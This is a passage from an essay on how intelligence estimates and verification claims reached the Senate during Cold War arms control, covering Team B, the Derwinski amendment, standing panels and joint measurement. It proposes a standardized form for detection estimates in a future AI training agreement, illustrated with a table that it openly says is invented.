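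Sometimes every agency makes the same mistake. In 1964 the joint estimate was that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 missiles by mid-1970, while the Air Force dissented with an estimate of 600 to 900. The Soviets reached 1,371. The estimators had assumed that Moscow would want only enough missiles to deter an attack, so the gap between the agencies' estimates was much smaller than the actual uncertainty.

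An agency can also use dissent to put pressure on the others. In April 1950 the CIA judged that having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviets to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau all dissented, and the CIA dropped the judgment two months later. Garthoff thinks the original judgment was sensible.

Where a dissent appears on the page also matters. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, complained in 1978 that estimators had long confined dissenters to "little footnotes" and had only recently let them set out their views beside the main text. He also thought analysts hedged so that they could later point to a paragraph that proved right. Stating each view as a range, with a date, would make such hedging harder.

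### Team B

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1979 recommendations also included regular "competitive analysis" of important questions about Soviet weapons, reflecting "a full range of expert points of view". Its report *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes an experiment that lacked such a range.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included Edward Teller, believed the estimates understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a competing analysis to President Ford. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, put this off by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and repeated the proposal in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, accepted it.

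The outsiders, known as Team B, formed three groups. Two studied the technical questions of Soviet missile accuracy and air defenses. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Members of the advisory board helped choose all three groups. The committee concluded that the choice of members for Pipes's group had "predetermined" its outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prominent and articulate opponents.

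Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, defended the selection. He wrote that the experiment was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. The estimates of the 1960s had indeed been far too low. But choosing people because they disagree suits a critique better than a second estimate, and Pipes's group also made forecasts.

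It concluded that within ten years the Soviets might well expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Garthoff compared its more specific claims with later evidence.

| Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | They had 235 |
| They would deploy a mobile missile defense system | They did not |
| The official estimate was wrong to expect few mobile SS-16 missiles | They deployed none |
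| They might upgrade SS-20s to intercontinental range | They upgraded none |
| The civilian economy was not holding back their strategic forces | They had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

Team B also found it ominous that American intelligence had no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines without sound. If finding a weapon and not finding one are both reasons for alarm, no observation can lower the estimate.

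Garthoff was not a neutral judge, having worked on estimates at the CIA and later on SALT I, but the bomber count doesn't depend on his opinions. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) is more sympathetic to Team B. It argues that some of the faults the team identified, including rivalry between agencies and the habit of looking at each weapon in isolation, still damage American assessments. Those criticisms could be right even though the team's forecasts were wrong.

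According to the Center for American Progress, a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates had also substantially overstated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B was therefore pushing for higher estimates when the official ones were already too high. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second expert doesn't help if both experts have the same bias.

Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. It had more effect in the newspapers, because somebody leaked its conclusions. One article wrongly reported that it had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

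According to the committee, the two technical groups did better because they and the agencies' analysts were willing to learn from each other. The committee judged how the groups worked and did not try to decide whose estimates were correct. Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true. He was right, but senators have to vote on a treaty before they know whether the estimates are true.

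A fairer contest would have set Pipes's group against outsiders who thought the estimates exaggerated the threat. Both groups would have answered the same question and given numbers that others could check later. Team B had been asked for alternative estimates, but Pipes's group spent much of its time criticizing earlier ones.

### The Derwinski amendment

Congress tried to have verification assessed before negotiators settled a treaty's terms. An amendment proposed by Representative Edward Derwinski, an Illinois Republican, became law in August 1977 as part of the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act Amendments of 1977*. The amendment required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to report how far "each element" of any significant proposal, American or foreign, could be verified with existing national technical means.

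Reporting on each element stops officials from hiding a weak provision behind a good overall grade. The law's harsh assumption about concealment, which is still in the current statute, kept officials from choosing an easy evasion scenario. However, the report did not have to cover what inspectors might add.

In February 1978, 16 months before SALT II was signed, the agency's director, Paul Warnke, sent senators a paper on verifying the proposed agreement. The paper may have been a response to the new law. It appears in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

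Ten years later the agency was slower, and it still hadn't finished its report in early February 1988, when hearings on the INF Treaty were already under way. Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, pointed this out. William Burns, the nominee to run the agency, agreed that a report was necessary and promised to speed it up. Helms then suggested that the Foreign Relations Committee wait for the report before finishing its work, according to an article in the CIA's file on the treaty. The agency's lateness had given him a legitimate argument for delay.

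Congress had created a similar duty in 1975, when it began requiring statements on how new weapons programs would affect arms control. The GAO (1977), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the first two sets of statements were both unsatisfactory. Courts could not enforce the requirement, and Congress removed it in 1994.

Congress has also weakened Derwinski's rule. Since 1999, the U.S. Code has required the Secretary of State, who inherited the duty, to report on a proposal only if the chairman or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks. The concealment assumption applies to reports on concluded agreements but not to those on proposals. Senators may therefore get the most demanding assessment only after the negotiators have finished.

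The law covers agreements on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament. It's unclear whether a limit on training AI models would count, so Congress might have to amend it again.

### Standing panels of scientists

Team B's sponsors chose its members after deciding what was wrong with the estimates. A standing panel already has its members when a dispute begins, which makes it harder to select them for their views on that dispute.

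A standing body isn't a complete safeguard. The advisory board behind Team B was one, and it still promoted one view. President Carter abolished it in 1977, and in 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had published the seismologists' calculations on Soviet tests, by cutting off its funds. A panel can also adopt its client's priorities, as the Air Force's scientific advisers did when they recommended a low correction for Soviet yields.

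The intelligence agencies once had a permanent board that reviewed draft estimates. Colby abolished it in 1973 and gave the work to individual officers, each with one deputy and no staff. Five years later the Intelligence Committee recommended giving the work back to a group. It also wanted outside panels to be "broadly representative" and more closely supervised than Team B had been.

Fixed terms and appointments by both parties would make a panel harder to pack, and a budget set several years ahead would make it harder to punish for its findings. The panel would also need to report before the vote, unlike the National Academies' first review of the test ban, which appeared more than two years after the Senate had rejected the treaty.

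For AI, it may be hard to find enough independent panel members, because many people who understand the subject work for AI companies or have proposed treaties themselves. A panel could also recruit power grid engineers and satellite image analysts, since they know about two of the main ways to find a data center and have less at stake.

### Measuring together

The two sides can sometimes settle a technical dispute by measuring something together, as they did at Semipalatinsk in 1988. START made such cooperation routine. Each side had to let the other inspect and measure every type of missile, broadcast its flight-test data without encryption, and hand over tapes of the data with the information needed to interpret them. In 1979, before START, American officials had been arguing about how to intercept such data from Turkey.

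The Intelligence Committee credited START's rules on test data with much of the agencies' confidence that they could monitor how many warheads each type of missile released in tests. But negotiators can exempt whatever they want to protect. The rules did not cover bombers or cruise missiles, which made both harder to monitor.

Joint measurement also can't reveal a site that the other side has kept secret, but two governments could test how well they find hidden AI data centers. Each would disguise several harmless data centers and challenge the other to locate them within a set time. This would provide evidence about concealed sites, which existing AI estimates lack. The results would be imperfect, because a government might save its best hiding methods for real cheating, and the searchers might hold back their best sensors.

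### A form for AI estimates

The government could require everyone who gives the Senate a detection estimate for an AI agreement to fill out the same form. They would state the violation, size, time and evasion they assumed, give their estimate as a range, and describe its basis, including what access inspectors would have. They would also list their interests and say what evidence would change their minds.

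A single score would be simpler but easier to manipulate. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START got 58.69 and the treaty banning biological weapons got 18.82. The score combines six features, such as how much access inspectors have, and an online tool lets users change the weights and see how the rankings change. This is a good way to explore the data, but an advocate could choose weights that favor a particular treaty. The score also describes only a treaty's rules and doesn't estimate the chance of catching a cheater.

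An advocate and an opponent of the same AI agreement might each fill in the form as follows. All the numbers, authors and trials are invented.

| | Advocate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Running an undeclared data center | Running undeclared data centers |
| Size | 50,000 chips in total | 50,000 chips in total |
| Time | 12 months | 3 months |
| Evasion assumed | One site, not disguised | Ten sites of 5,000 chips, disguised as factories |
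| Range | 86–95% | 6–26% |
| Basis | Satellite searches for 40 known sites, giving a 15–22% chance of discovery per month; inspectors can visit any suspected site | Five engineers' judgment that each site has a 0.2–1% chance of discovery per month; inspectors can visit only declared sites |
| Author's interests | Works for the department that negotiated the agreement | Works for a research group that a chip maker helps to fund |
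| Evidence that would change it | Monitors miss more than a fifth of similar sites in a year-long blind test | Monitors find three of ten disguised test sites within three months |

Both ranges come from the same calculation as the hidden-missile example, so a senator's staff can see how much each assumption matters. The opponent's range would rise to 21–70 percent if the opponent allowed 12 months, and the advocate's would fall to 39–53 percent if the advocate allowed only three. The deadline explains part of the disagreement and concealment much of the rest. The staff could ask AI researchers how soon a secret training run would produce a benefit, and ask the government to run the test with disguised sites.

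If one disguise works equally well for all ten sites, discoveries are not independent, and the opponent's range falls to about 1–3 percent. The form would make it easier for senators to notice the independence assumption and ask about it.

People are poor judges of their own bias, as the forensic experts showed, so committee staff should check the entry on interests. They should also keep the completed forms. In 1978 the Intelligence Committee recommended noting in new estimates any findings that had proved earlier ones wrong, which is much easier when the earlier ones include a number and a deadline.

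### Objections to being this specific

Publishing cheating scenarios could help cheaters, but a competent government can think of most of them itself, especially if outsiders came up with them without secret knowledge. It would learn more from the detection estimates, which would show which schemes are most likely to work. The committee could publish a range for a broad group of schemes and keep the estimate for each scheme secret.

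That still leaves the public dependent on officials to decide what to withhold, and they tend to withhold too much. In January 1978 John Sparkman, the chairman of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, complained that the administration's censored testimony on SALT would add little to public understanding, and noted that much of the material was already public. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed to another review but still withheld parts that discussed specific negotiating positions. Senators would probably have to bargain over the published form of an estimate in the same way.

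A known threshold might also invite cheating just below it. The government can classify the number and still protest smaller violations. If the military has set the threshold correctly, a cheater who stays below it gains little military advantage. This last argument is weaker for AI, because better training methods could make a threshold of 50,000 chips much too high within two years. Each form would therefore need an expiry date, after which its author would have to revise it.

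Senators may prefer not to have a clear estimate. Supporters who disagree about what a treaty must detect can all vote for "effective verification", but a precise statement might divide them. A clear standard also makes a later violation harder to ignore. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes a warning that democratic governments might have serious political difficulty reacting to a violation.

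Presidents have benefited from vagueness too. In the SALT I talks, Nixon told the American negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. According to Krass, chief negotiator Gerard Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were very unlikely to accept. Nixon would have found it harder to use the demand to block a ban if he had been required to state which violations the inspections would catch and how much they would improve the odds of detection.

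Under the 1999 amendment, the senior minority member of the Foreign Relations Committee can request a report on a proposal without the majority's consent. If Congress required the Secretary of State to use the form for that report, the member could ask for a completed form even if most senators preferred ambiguity, though those senators could still ignore it.
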